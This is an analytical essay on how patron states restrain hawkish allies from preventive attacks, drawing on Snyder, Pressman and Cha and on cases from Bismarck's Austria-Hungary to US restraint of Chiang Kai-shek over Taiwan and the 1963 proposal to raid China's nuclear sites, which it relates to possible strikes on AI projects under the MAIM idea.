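# How patrons restrain hawkish allies from preventive attacks, and what would hold back a coalition member set on striking an AI project

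## What alliance restraint is and when it is expected to work

Alliance restraint is an attempt by one ally, successful or not, to stop another from starting or continuing a military policy, such as an air strike, an invasion or a war. The restraining state is usually a patron, a stronger ally that the weaker one depends on for protection, arms or money. The hawkish ally is the one that wants to attack. Otto von Bismarck restrained Austria-Hungary in the 1880s, Dwight Eisenhower restrained Taiwan and South Korea in the 1950s, and George H. W. Bush restrained Israel in 1991.

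A similar problem could arise over artificial intelligence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Several allies might make such a threat together, and one of them might want to carry it out when the others do not. The evidence on what would restrain that ally comes from past disputes between allies, mostly over conventional wars and in a few cases over nuclear reactors.

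### The patron's dilemma

A patron wants its ally strong enough to deter an enemy but not bold enough to attack it, and measures that serve the first aim tend to undermine the second. Zagare and Kilgour (2006) examine this problem in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, taking its name from the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing. They argue that a strong promise of protection creates moral hazard: the protected state takes more risks because its protector will share the consequences, and it may provoke the confrontation the patron hoped to avoid. If the promise is weak, the enemy may conclude that it can press its grievance by force.

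States in an alliance fear both entrapment, in which an ally draws them into a war they do not want, and abandonment, in which an ally withholds support they had counted on. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, treats the tension between these fears as a dilemma built into alliances, because a patron that backs its ally without reserve risks entrapment, while one that hedges gives the ally reason to look for friends elsewhere. He also notes that restraint closely resembles deterrence, since a state deters an enemy by threatening to use force and can restrain an ally by threatening not to use force on the ally's behalf. The patron therefore faces a trade-off, because a vague commitment gives it more bargaining power over the ally and an explicit one gives it more over the adversary.

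Many governments have tried to restrain an ally and deter its opponent at the same time by staying vague toward both. In April 1912 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused to commit Britain to fight beside France in all circumstances, but also refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay out. American policy under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 leaves open when Washington would fight for Taiwan, so Beijing has to allow for intervention and Taipei cannot count on it. Snyder lists four aims that a patron straddling in this way must balance: restraining the ally, not alienating it, deterring the opponent, and not provoking it. What the patron tells its ally in confidence may reach the opponent, which limits how much its messages to the two can differ. Snyder judges that a mixed policy can bring a better outcome than plain support or plain restraint, but also risks a worse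 one. Zagare and Kilgour reach a compatible result with a formal model, in which straddling never deters an adversary that would rather fight than back down.

Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that they have identified no case in which the United States fought to defend a partner that an American commitment had emboldened to act aggressively. But it also reports that Washington allied with states it thought posed this risk, and attached conditions to those alliances to reduce it. The lack of known cases could therefore mean either that the danger was small or that American officials managed a real danger well.

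Whether restraint works also depends on the kind of attack the ally is considering. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. A retaliatory attack answers one that has already happened. A patron can plausibly ask an ally planning a preventive attack to wait, although the ally will reply that every month of delay makes the rival harder to stop. An ally that expects an attack within hours cannot wait without risking being hit first. The public usually demands retaliation, but forgoing it may do the ally little military harm. A lever is any specific means of restraint, such as a threat, a withheld supply, a treaty clause requiring consent, a payment or a substitute for the attack. Because of these differences between attacks, a lever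 that worked against retaliation may fail against a preventive strike, and many of the best-documented cases concern retaliation or invasion.

### Pressman's account of success and failure

In *Warring Friends*, the political scientist Jeremy Pressman compares attempts at alliance restraint and asks why some succeed. He defines alliance restraint as a diplomatic effort, actual or anticipated, to influence an ally to give up a military policy that it is planning or already pursuing. These policies include wars, interventions, arms sales, nuclear programs and the formation of new alliances. He also defines alliances broadly, by some combination of shared interest, exchanged benefits, security cooperation, written agreements and an expectation that the tie will continue. Two states can be allies under this definition without having signed anything, so he can treat the United States and Israel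 as allies.

By his test, restraint fails when the hawkish ally goes ahead despite the objections. It succeeds when that ally drops the policy, modifies it, or accepts a substitute, meaning something the patron offers or does that serves the purpose of the attack it wants to prevent. This standard is generous, since an ally that scales back its plan but still attacks could count as either a success or a failure. It also leaves open whether the patron caused the change, because governments abandon war plans for reasons of their own. The word "anticipated" implies a gap in the historical record, because an ally that expects a refusal may never raise its plan, and few documents would show that it had been restrained. The cases historians can study therefore probably overrepresent stubborn allies.

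Pressman distinguishes alliance restraint from two similar practices. The first is deterrence or compellence, the terms scholars use when a state tries to stop a non-ally, which it may do by threatening or using force. A restraining ally may coerce its partner but almost never threatens to attack it. The second is what Timothy Crawford calls pivotal deterrence, in which a third state keeps two rivals from fighting by leaving both unsure which side it would take. In alliance restraint, the third state has already chosen a side, and it restrains its ally while deterring the ally's enemy. Pressman concedes that one version of Crawford's strategy comes very close to this.

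Pressman's main argument is that restraint depends on the strong ally actually using its resources, which might be money, weapons, diplomatic cover or troops. He calls this power mobilization. Powerful allies often confine themselves to advice, warnings and expressions of concern, all of which a determined partner can ignore. An alliance makes the strong ally's resources easier to use, because allies exchange information, watch each other more closely than strangers can, and have channels for linking issues or arranging side payments. Joining an alliance in order to restrain a partner also sends a costly signal, because the partner can see that the restrainer has accepted real risks to gain a say.

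Pressman argues that a strong ally will mobilize its power to restrain a weaker one only under three conditions. First, it must not be deceived. A government that does not know about a planned attack cannot make its help conditional on cancelling it, which is why the secrecy around the Suez invasion of 1956 matters so much to the theory. Second, its leadership must be united, because an ally that hears an objection from one minister and encouragement from another can act on the encouragement. Third, the effort must serve the strong state's highest national security aims, because using power on a friend strains the alliance, may weaken the friend's defenses, and often angers the friend's supporters in the strong state. In 1991 the United States was willing to accept these consequences to keep Israel from retaliating against Iraq, since it feared that Israeli strikes would break up the coalition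 it was leading in the war.

The last condition applies only when the stronger ally is restraining the weaker one. The stronger ally may then have to use its resources to create an alternative to the attack, because a hawkish ally usually has a real security problem that a veto would leave unsolved. A patron that offers another way to deal with the threat is asking the ally to give up less.

These conditions are meant to describe both when a strong state will stop a weaker ally from going to war and when it will override a weaker ally's objections to war. If the strong state is confused, divided or only mildly interested, the weaker ally may get its way, whether it is pushing for war or against it.

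In *Leashes or lemmings?*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, Pressman (2002) proposed a theory of "rational restraint", modeled on rational deterrence theory, in which success depends on capabilities, interests and communication. A restrainer needs the means to hurt or help its ally, a sufficient stake in the outcome, and a message that the ally understands. He tested the theory on Anglo-American decisions over Iran in 1951, Indochina in 1954 and Suez in 1956. His later book keeps much of this theory but also considers politics within governments. The emphasis shifts from having capabilities to using them, and deception and divided leadership help to explain why a state with ample means does nothing. This brings Pressman close to the neoclassical realists, who explain foreign policy by tracing how domestic politics distorts a state's response to its international position.

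The revision makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. An analyst who already knows that restraint failed can easily conclude that the patron never really mobilized, or that the issue did not affect its highest aims. The claim about highest aims is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because officials rarely rank their aims in writing beforehand. Deception is the easiest condition to check, since archives and memoirs tend to show who knew what and when.

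### Rival explanations

According to the oldest alternative theory, states that dominate world politics should also dominate their alliances, so a patron's wishes should prevail. A second school argues nearly the reverse, that shared norms of consultation or common institutions give weaker allies influence out of proportion to their strength, and that the alliance's habits constrain the stronger member.

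The alliance between Britain and the United States in the 1950s is a useful test of both views, because the United States was the stronger partner throughout the decade. Britain refrained from intervening in Iran in 1951, as Washington wished. In 1954 the United States held back from intervening in Indochina when Britain would not join it. Washington made commitments to Taiwan in 1954 and 1955 that Britain opposed. In 1956 Britain invaded Egypt against American wishes and later withdrew. Pressman concludes from these mixed results that neither rival explanation fits. Institutions matter in his account, but as tools that a strong ally can use when it chooses to. These episodes show that a gap in power does not predict the result by itself, though a handful of cases between two friendly democracies cannot refute a general theory.

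Another possible explanation is domestic opinion. Leaders may back down because their own voters and legislators dislike the war, whatever the ally says. Pressman rejected this explanation in his thesis, but his later emphasis on united leadership gives domestic politics some role, though only among top leaders.

Snyder's approach, the most serious competitor, starts from each ally's bargaining position. His book *Alliance politics* examines twenty-two episodes of bargaining within European alliances between 1879 and 1914. In his account, a patron's influence over an ally depends on whether the ally believes its threat to withhold support (credibility), how much each side cares about the dispute (interests), how badly each needs the other (dependence), and how firmly the patron has already promised support (commitment). A patron should be in a strong position to say no when it has little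 at stake in the dispute, its ally cannot survive alone, and its promise is loosely worded.

Two kinds of dependence complicate almost every case of restraint. In his 1984 article, Snyder distinguishes direct dependence, the need for an ally's military help, from indirect dependence, the interest in keeping an ally out of enemy hands. The stronger partner usually has less direct dependence and more indirect dependence than the weaker one. During the Cold War, the European members of NATO needed American forces more than the United States needed theirs, but the United States could not let Western Europe fall under Soviet power. A weak ally that understands this knows that its patron's threat to abandon it is partly bluff.

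France before 1914 is an example of this calculus between near-equals. Snyder judged that France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, but that Britain was the more dependent partner in its relationship with France. France therefore strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, and strengthened its ties with Britain by getting a firmer commitment from London.

Snyder's and Pressman's accounts are largely compatible, because Snyder explains what leverage a patron has and Pressman explains whether its leaders will use it. A government with every advantage Snyder lists may still do no more than complain.

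### Alliances made to restrain

States sometimes form an alliance wholly or partly to control the new ally, an arrangement called a pact of restraint. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in the 1970s that states also use alliances to manage their partners, contrary to the assumption that they ally only to pool their strength against an enemy. He has traced this use of alliances to the end of the Napoleonic Wars. As 1914-1918-online's *Alliances and Great Power relations in Europe, 1815-1871* summarizes his view, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia kept their wartime coalition in peacetime after 1814 and used it to preserve the settlement, partly by watching France and partly by cooperating among themselves. They brought France in in 1818.

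Patricia Weitsman (2003), in *Dangerous Alliances*, extends the point to states that distrust each other. She uses the term "tethering" for rivals allying to contain their own hostility, with each accepting some limit on its freedom in return for a limit on the other's. Her cases come from the decades before the First World War. The Three Emperors' League of Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary fits the pattern, since two of its members were competing for the Balkans. Unlike a patron's restraint of its client, tethering is mutual, and neither side need depend on the other for its survival. It lasts only as long as both find it useful.

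G. John Ikenberry, reviewing Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2012), reads the book as finding that the wish to restrain an ally matters as much in forming alliances as the wish for mutual protection. That is a strong claim to base on selected cases. The two motives are also hard to separate, since a state that wants to control an ally must normally offer it protection to gain the chance to do so. A government watching two neighbors sign a treaty may likewise see a hostile alliance when one signatory mainly wants to restrain the other.

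The best-known modern version concerns the American alliances in East Asia. In *Powerplay*, Victor Cha (2009) asks why the United States built a single collective alliance in Europe but separate two-way alliances with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. His answer is the "powerplay", an unequal alliance that the stronger state designs to gain the greatest possible control over the smaller one's actions. American officials wanted to contain communism in Asia, but they also worried about "rogue allies", fiercely anticommunist leaders who might start a war to strengthen their position at home and pull the United States into it. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek on Taiwan were both in unfinished civil wars, and both said openly that they meant to recover lost territory.

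In Cha and Myers's *Powerplay*, a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, Cha explained why Washington thought it could not distance itself from reckless allies like Rhee and Chiang. Under the domino theory, the belief that one country's fall to communism would lead to the fall of its neighbors, the United States would have to rescue either man even from a war he had caused. This is an acute form of Snyder's indirect dependence. Since a threat to abandon them would not have been credible, the Truman and Eisenhower administrations moved closer to both, made each government dependent on American aid, and then adjusted the flow of aid whenever trouble threatened. Cha cites Eisenhower's refusal to approve a shipment of aircraft for Chiang until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. Cha said these efforts worked only some of the time.

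Cha argues that two-way ties gave the United States more control than a regional pact would have, because in a larger body it would have had to put its wishes to something like a committee vote, where small allies could combine. Facing Washington alone, each ally had one main source of arms and money and no partners to bargain alongside. As evidence, Cha notes that the United States responded coolly when Rhee, Chiang and President Elpidio Quirino of the Philippines proposed an Asian counterpart to NATO.

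Some of the record fits this account less well. NSC 125/2, an American policy paper of August 1952, favored collective security arrangements in the Pacific. The drafters of the 1953 defense treaty with South Korea presented it as a step toward a broader regional system. When John Foster Dulles sounded out Australia and New Zealand about a grouping that would include Japan, both refused because they still feared the Japanese, and Japan did not want it either. Washington may therefore have ended up with separate alliances partly because nothing else was available, and discovered their value for control along the way. The control was real in either case, but the documents cast doubt on how far anyone planned it from the beginning.

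### Germany and Austria-Hungary, 1879–1914

Germany tightened its control over a hawkish ally, Austria-Hungary, and later gave that control up. In a secret treaty of 7 October 1879, Germany promised to help Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack. Zagare and Kilgour write that the treaty was meant both to discourage Russia and to encourage Austria-Hungary to settle its quarrel with Russia over the Balkans. By 1881 the three empires had renewed the Three Emperors' League.

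In the 1880s, Bismarck used conditions on German help to restrain Austria-Hungary. According to Günther Kronenbitter in 1914-1918-online, he insisted that Germany would owe assistance only if Vienna had first cleared its actions with Berlin and the Russian attack that followed was "unprovoked". Austria-Hungary could still act in the Balkans without Berlin's approval, but it would then have to face Russia without German help. The arrangement required no weapons or money from Germany, but it depended entirely on Berlin's willingness to keep judging each Austrian move on its merits.

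Later German leaders were less strict. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and 1909, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow feared that Austria-Hungary would drift toward Britain and France if Germany failed to support it. That fear now outweighed concern about where Austria-Hungary might lead Germany, and he backed its annexation of Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the winter of 1912–13. Serbia had gained ground in the First Balkan War, and Austrian leaders considered using force against it. Their motive was largely preventive, since they feared what a larger Serbia would become. Germany withheld its support as the crisis with Russia sharpened, and Austria-Hungary backed down. Kronenbitter counts the episode among the clearest cases of a prewar alliance calming a crisis.

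It is less clear who deserves the credit. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the historian John Röhl argues that Germany had already decided to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia, and that the threat of British intervention deterred Berlin at the last minute, on 8 December 1912. If Röhl is right, Germany restrained its ally because an adversary had deterred Germany itself.

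Austrian officials learned from that winter. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, they made sure of German approval before acting, and wanted it in a form that Berlin could not take back. Bethmann-Hollweg's *Telegram to the German Ambassador at Vienna* (1914), which the German chancellor sent on 6 July, gave them that assurance, which became known as the "blank check". Austria-Hungary now planned an attack in response to the assassination, but much of its purpose was preventive, because its foreign ministry expected the monarchy to lose its standing as a great power before long unless the balance in the Balkans changed.

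Berlin did try to slow Vienna, but only at the end of July, when Russian military measures made a general war likely. Its leaders were also divided, so the attempt did not meet Pressman's condition of united leadership. Bethmann-Hollweg was urging Vienna to consider mediation while the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was pressing it to mobilize against Russia.

The deeper reason for the change was that by the early summer of 1914 German leaders had come to share Vienna's belief that time favored Russia and its partners, and they saw Austria-Hungary as their one remaining reliable ally. Some historians, following Fritz Fischer, argue that Germany wanted the war, in which case nobody entrapped it. Even if they are wrong, a patron that accepts its ally's preventive reasoning has little motive to restrain it. Bismarck had kept the right to refuse Austria-Hungary support, but his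 successors no longer wished to use it. The earlier restraint also had a drawback, because Austria-Hungary learned from it to demand a firmer promise the next time.

### When the weaker ally does the restraining

A weaker ally can restrain a stronger one. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note that most writing on alliances assumes strong states fear entrapment and weak ones fear abandonment, although a weak state may have good reason to fear that a strong ally's actions will endanger it. The weak state has little control over its ally and may suffer heavily from the consequences. Kronenbitter gives an early example from the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, when Austria-Hungary's attitude helped to moderate Germany.

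Britain also restrained the United States in 1954. French forces were under siege at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam, and France asked Washington for direct military support. This would have been an intervention to rescue a partner that was losing a war, not a preventive or pre-emptive attack. According to Pressman, the United States would act only with Britain. Britain refused, Washington turned down the French request, and the garrison fell in May.

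Britain could not physically prevent American air strikes, but it could influence the decision by withholding its consent. Leaders of Congress had told the administration that they wanted allies involved, which made British participation close to a requirement. The case is weaker evidence for British influence than it looks, because Eisenhower had little appetite for another land war in Asia a year after the Korean armistice, and the British refusal gave him a respectable reason to do what he may have preferred anyway. In Pressman's terms, the United States never mobilized its power to override the objection.

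In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq even though France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all tried in different ways to stop it. The invasion was a preventive attack in the sense used here because no Iraqi attack was imminent, although the Bush administration called its policy pre-emption. It is therefore closer than Indochina to the kind of attack that matters most for AI projects.

The two cases differ mainly in what the objectors controlled, and less in how strongly they objected. In 1954, Washington had made British participation a condition for acting. In 2003, it treated no ally as indispensable in that way, and Britain, whose support carried the most weight, took part. President Bush and his closest advisers also considered removing Saddam Hussein vital to American security, and Pressman would expect a strong state to override its allies' objections in such a case. Turkey came closest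 to having real leverage, because American planners wanted to send an armored division through its territory into northern Iraq. The Turkish parliament refused passage on 1 March, but the invasion began less than three weeks later, with the main ground force attacking from Kuwait.

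## How Washington kept Taiwan from attacking the mainland, 1954–1965

Chiang Kai-shek lost the Chinese civil war to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan, which American officials of the time called Formosa. His Nationalist government, the Republic of China, still claimed all of China. For most of this period he wanted to invade the mainland to resume the civil war, which is not strictly a preventive attack. By the early 1960s, however, he was arguing that the Communists were unusually weak and would soon recover. In 1963 his son asked Washington to help with a plainly preventive raid on the sites where China was building its first atomic bomb.

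Chiang could not expect to win alone. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 221st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954), Secretary of State Dulles told Eisenhower that Chiang, like Syngman Rhee in South Korea, wanted to take the offensive. The Nationalist foreign minister, George Yeh, had told Dulles repeatedly that his government had no real future without a general war. The United States would have done most of the fighting in such a war. Chiang had reason to think it would have to, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the collapse of his government would jeopardize the whole American military position in the Far East. The United States therefore could not easily stand aside if a failed invasion brought a Communist counterattack on Taiwan. Eisenhower thought that general war with China would also mean general war with the Soviet Union.

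### The treaty and the notes of December 1954

In June 1950 Harry Truman held Chiang back by ordering the Seventh Fleet to stop attacks across the Taiwan Strait in both directions. In February 1953 Eisenhower withdrew the part of the order that protected the mainland. That same year Taipei agreed to consult Washington before any major offensive, a much weaker commitment than agreeing to ask permission. The State Department's *The China Area* lists this commitment.

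The defense treaty that Chiang's government proposed in December 1953 gave Washington a chance to restrain Chiang further. In October 1954 Assistant Secretary of State Walter Robertson went to Taipei and told him that the Senate would not ratify a treaty without an understanding that any offensive action required mutual agreement. McConaughy (1954) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Robertson also told Chiang that New Zealand was about to ask the UN Security Council for a cease-fire around the offshore islands, small Nationalist outposts close to the mainland coast. Chiang saw this as a first step toward a Communist takeover of Taiwan. He answered that a pact might offset the harm if the two governments announced it first, and he wanted that reassurance enough to accept an American veto over his own offensive.

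The U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955) contains the treaty of 2 December 1954 and the notes that Dulles and Yeh exchanged eight days later. In Article V, each side recognized that an armed attack on the other's territories in the West Pacific would endanger its own safety, and declared that it would act in accordance with its constitutional processes. Article VI limited the Chinese territories to Taiwan and the Pescadores, an island group in the strait. It left out the offshore islands, but the two governments could add territory by agreement. Either party could end the treaty with a year's notice.

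The restraint is in the notes, under which the use of force by either party, from Taiwan or any other territory the Nationalists held or might later hold, "will be a matter of joint agreement". The only exception is emergency action that is clearly self-defense. A final sentence required mutual agreement before Chiang could move jointly built forces off Taiwan in numbers that would substantially weaken its defense. Dulles had worried that Chiang might strip the island of troops to reinforce the offshore outposts and leave the Americans to make up the shortfall.

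Washington could therefore forbid attacks from a larger area than it had promised to defend. If Chiang had landed troops on the mainland, the notes would have required American consent for any further attack from the beachhead, but the treaty would not have entitled him to American help there. On paper, the United States needed his consent as well. In *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, Dulles (1954) thought that this reciprocity should make the Nationalists welcome publicity for the notes. When he initialed the draft, Dulles (1954) assured Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President* that it secured the American interest in Taiwan without enabling the Nationalists "to involve us in a war with Communist China".

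The notes included no penalty for breaking them. They restrained Chiang because he relied on American arms and protection. The bargain also left unclear whether the United States would defend the offshore islands, because Dulles wanted to "fuzz up" the American position so that Beijing could not be sure of taking them unopposed. Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid program, thought Chiang should not station troops where Washington did not mean to help. He argued for saying plainly that the United States would not defend the islands, but Dulles preferred to keep his options open.

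### The crisis of 1958

Stassen's worry proved sound. By 1958 Chiang had massed a large part of his army on the offshore islands of Quemoy and Matsu. Some American commanders believed he had done so deliberately, so that Washington could not let the islands fall without endangering Taiwan. Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy on 23 August, and American warships then escorted Nationalist supply convoys toward the island, which lay outside the treaty area. This was the closest Chiang came to entrapping his patron. He now wanted to retaliate with an air campaign against the guns and airfields on the mainland, and Washington urged him not to begin one.

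Dulles flew to Taipei in October. In the communiqué that followed, Chiang publicly renounced force as his way back to the mainland and promised to pursue what he called his "sacred mission" by peaceful means. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles, Chiang Agree Not to Use* (1958) quoted Dulles as adding that the United States was "not going to attack or tolerate attacks against the Chinese Communists" in the strait. In return, the communiqué acknowledged that the defense of Quemoy and Matsu was closely related to the defense of Taiwan.

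The renunciation of force was looser than news reports implied. The communiqué called political principles, not force, the "principal means" of recovering the mainland, which left room for force as a secondary means. Chiang had made the promise publicly in his own name, so breaking it would embarrass him as well as Washington, but within three years he was planning an invasion.

### The invasion plans of 1961–62

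The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward persuaded Chiang that the mainland was ready to revolt. In April 1961 Taiwan's military opened a secret office to plan the invasion, known as Project National Glory. The plans Taipei showed the Americans began with airdrops of 200 to 300 men, but American officials suggested 20-man teams. According to the notes to Kennedy's *Draft Message From President Kennedy to the Assistant Secretary of State*, Taipei spent months preparing these smaller drops and then declined to carry them out, saying they would be too small to be useful.

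In February 1962 Chiang told William Bundy, a Pentagon official, that he needed only American "tacit agreement" and perhaps some secret logistic support, not American participation. Everett Drumright, the American ambassador in Taipei, advised against a flat refusal, warning in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* that it risked "Chiang's jumping off on his own on some risky adventure". He and his colleagues recommended keeping Chiang in discussions, asking for details of his plans and pressing him for real intelligence that the mainland population would revolt.

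The White House took a similar position. Its 31 March instructions to Ray Cline, the CIA's station chief in Taipei, appear in the State Department's *Memorandum to the Chief of the Central Intelligence Agency Station in Taipei* (1962). Cline could discuss a single airdrop of up to 200 men. The United States would prepare two C-123 transport planes for it but keep them on American soil and train the Chinese crews there, which would take about six months. Kennedy added by hand that Washington had not decided to go ahead. An earlier draft had allowed Cline to "engage in joint" planning, but an editor crossed this out and wrote "maintain close liaison".

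Chiang took the offer calmly. Cline reported in the CIA's *Report of Dr. Cline's Meeting with President Chiang Kai-shek* (1962) that Chiang had hoped for more but had not expected it, and would avoid rash action. Cline believed both sides understood that a six-month wait had begun, and he hoped to use it to give Chiang's planners a more realistic view of their chances. Chiang also warned him that long frustration might lead junior officers to revolt. Chiang may really have feared this, but the warning was also useful to him because Washington dreaded the collapse of his government.

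That summer Taipei asked for bombers and landing ships, which it would need for a full invasion. In *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Harriman)*, Harriman (1962) told the new ambassador, Admiral Alan Kirk, to refuse them "under present circumstances" without making the refusal sound final. He wanted only two C-123s sent to Taiwan, because more might raise Chiang's hopes for the 200-man drops. He saw no urgent need to test conditions on the mainland with small teams, but he valued the drops as a way of "containing and diverting" the pressure for larger operations. He accepted a study of whether Taiwan could land troops to support an uprising, on the understanding that it was meant to show Chiang the difficulties.

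Kennedy approved these instructions. Later in August he also approved a 20-man drop to gather intelligence, which Taipei had proposed after dismissing teams of that size the year before. The Americans had bargained Chiang down without having to threaten him, by offering a substitute and keeping control of the equipment needed for anything larger. The method had few drawbacks, although it kept alive an ambition that Washington hoped would fade.

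### The message through Warsaw

Beijing could not know that Washington was using the planning to delay an attack. In June 1962 China built up its forces in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and American officials could not tell whether it was preparing to attack the offshore islands or to defend against an invasion. Talk of an invasion had been coming out of Taipei for months, and Kennedy's choice of Kirk, an admiral with experience of amphibious warfare, had added to the speculation.

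On the evening of 22 June, Harriman invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to his house for a drink and told him that the United States had no intention "under existing circumstances" of encouraging or supporting an attack on the mainland. Harriman noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he also cited Chiang's agreement to take no offensive action without first consulting the United States and getting its consent. The next day the American ambassador to Poland, John Cabot, gave the same assurance to his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan, in Warsaw, where the two governments held talks because they had no diplomatic relations. Kennedy repeated the position in public on 27 June.

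The assurance gave Beijing less reason to strike first. It also weakened Chiang, whose threats had depended partly on uncertainty about what the Americans would do. Snyder warns that an opponent may learn what a patron tells its ally in confidence, and in this case Washington chose to pass the message on. Harriman kept up deterrence in the same conversation by replying "why not?" when Dobrynin expressed surprise that the United States might help defend the offshore islands.

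The small raids kept Chiang occupied, but they undercut the message because Beijing saw them as evidence that the Americans were helping him. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* reports a 1963 meeting in which Wang accused Washington of backing Nationalist operations on the mainland and described how Chinese forces had wiped out commandos that June.

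Washington also could not treat an invasion as Chiang's affair alone, as Chiang had suggested when he asked for tacit agreement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Kennedy's press conference of 22 May 1963 quotes him as saying that the treaty provided for "very close consultation" before any such action. He added that an invasion would, in practice, involve the United States.

### The proposal to raid China's nuclear sites, 1963

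In September 1963 Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, who ran Taiwan's security services, visited Washington. He brought his father's promise not to invade the mainland for eighteen months unless there was a rebellion there, and in return he wanted more American help with clandestine operations. He also wanted to attack China's nuclear program. China had not yet tested a bomb and was not about to attack Taiwan, so the attack would have been preventive. It is the closest parallel in the Taiwan record to a strike on an AI project, because the target was a technology program.

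Chiang put the idea to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on 10 September. According to the State Department's *Draft Minutes* (1963), he said his government had located missile sites and atomic installations and wanted to work with the United States on ways to remove them. Taiwan would take full political responsibility and needed only transportation and technical assistance. He argued that the Communist regime was weaker than at any time since 1949 and that Moscow would not come to its aid. He also said that "time is the key element", because the Communists would become a greater menace if they solved their present difficulties.

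Bundy told Chiang that Washington gave high priority to weakening the mainland regime, "particularly its nuclear growth", and would examine any possibility carefully. But he doubted that larger operations would do better than Taiwan's small ones, which had achieved little. He also feared that a major attack in which the United States played the dominant part would drive the Soviet Union and China back together. Before any action, he wanted a sound estimate of Communist strength and a judgment of what the operation would gain politically and what harm a failure would do.

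CIA officials were more encouraging when Chiang discussed airborne raids with them. When he met Kennedy on 11 September, the president asked whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, about 2,000 kilometers from Taiwan, without being shot down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had told him the operation was feasible. Kennedy did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of CIA-trained exiles in Cuba in 1961, and said that the two governments needed better intelligence first. Pressman would expect an ally to exploit this kind of division between the CIA and the president. Chiang could do little with it because the raid depended on American transport, and Kennedy, who doubted the plan, decided whether to provide it.

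Before Chiang left, he and CIA director John McCone agreed to set up a joint group to study raids by Nationalist teams on the nuclear sites. Any operation would need approval at the highest level of both governments. According to the CIA's *Notes for Mr. McCone* (1963), by 1 October Chiang had gone home understanding that Washington would not support "any abrupt move" to retake the mainland by force, and his father had accepted the American position paper.

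Washington was also looking for ways to stop China's nuclear program. Burr and Richelson published many of the relevant documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). In January 1963 Harriman suggested to Kennedy that the United States and the Soviet Union might together compel China to stop. In April the Joint Chiefs completed a study of ways to force China into a nuclear test ban, ranging from diplomatic pressure to a nuclear strike. The options included sabotage or invasion by Chiang's forces, but the Chiefs thought joint measures with Moscow had the best chance. In June, officials at a White House meeting on the test ban discussed an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) traced the remark to the diary of Glenn Seaborg, chairman of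 the Atomic Energy Commission, and noted that the official published record omits it. In July Kennedy had Harriman sound out Nikita Khrushchev about acting against the program or accepting American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

The two allies therefore agreed on the aim but disagreed about who should control the action. Washington wanted to decide when and how to act, and a raid launched by Taipei on its own could have ruined the American approach to Moscow. A patron finds it hard to refuse such an ally outright, because it cannot claim that the threat is imaginary. Joint study let the Americans take the proposal seriously while keeping the decision for themselves.

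American officials went on considering an attack of their own for another year. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes in December 1963, and the CIA studied the use of Taiwanese sabotage teams into 1964. That September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against unprovoked unilateral action, although they still saw possibilities for acting with Moscow. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Eight days later, Chiang Kai-shek challenged Washington to give him the means to destroy China's nuclear installations. Cline briefed him instead, and the American embassy judged the briefing highly successful in strengthening Taipei's confidence.

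A raid in 1963 could easily have hit the wrong place. American analysts believed that Baotou housed a plutonium reactor and that China's first bomb would use plutonium. They were wrong about both. The bomb used enriched uranium, and the enrichment plant was at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought too small to make weapons-grade material. Taiwan's intelligence service believed that Lanzhou was already active in 1963, but Washington appears not to have believed the report. Kennedy was right to distrust the intelligence, though his own analysts were partly to blame for its errors.

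### How much credit restraint deserves

Chiang could raid the coast without new American equipment, and he did, but he could not mount a full invasion. A CIA report of May 1962 put Taiwan's sealift at 68 landing craft, enough for one reinforced division. The invasion plan called for a marine division to land first, two or three army divisions to follow, and six to nine more to reinforce them, with an armored division in support. The CIA's *Status of GRC Mainland Recovery Planning as of Late April 1962* (1962) says Chiang also wanted to begin with a large airdrop, for which he needed transport planes. Washington denied him what he lacked most by withholding landing ships and letting only two C-123 transport planes go to Taiwan. An ally that depends on its patron for the means of attack is much easier to restrain than one that already owns them.

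It is uncertain whether Chiang meant to invade the mainland. After visiting Taipei in September 1954, Dulles told the National Security Council that Chiang still spoke of reconquest but without his former conviction. Eisenhower replied that Chiang's only hope was a general uprising that would call him back "like Napoleon from Elba", according to the record the State Department later published. The promise of return also held Chiang's regime together. He told Robertson in 1954 that a cease-fire would deprive his troops of their mission, and threatening to invade dependably got him American attention and equipment. If Chiang mainly needed the prospect of an invasion, he might have found an American veto convenient, because he could blame Washington for the delay.

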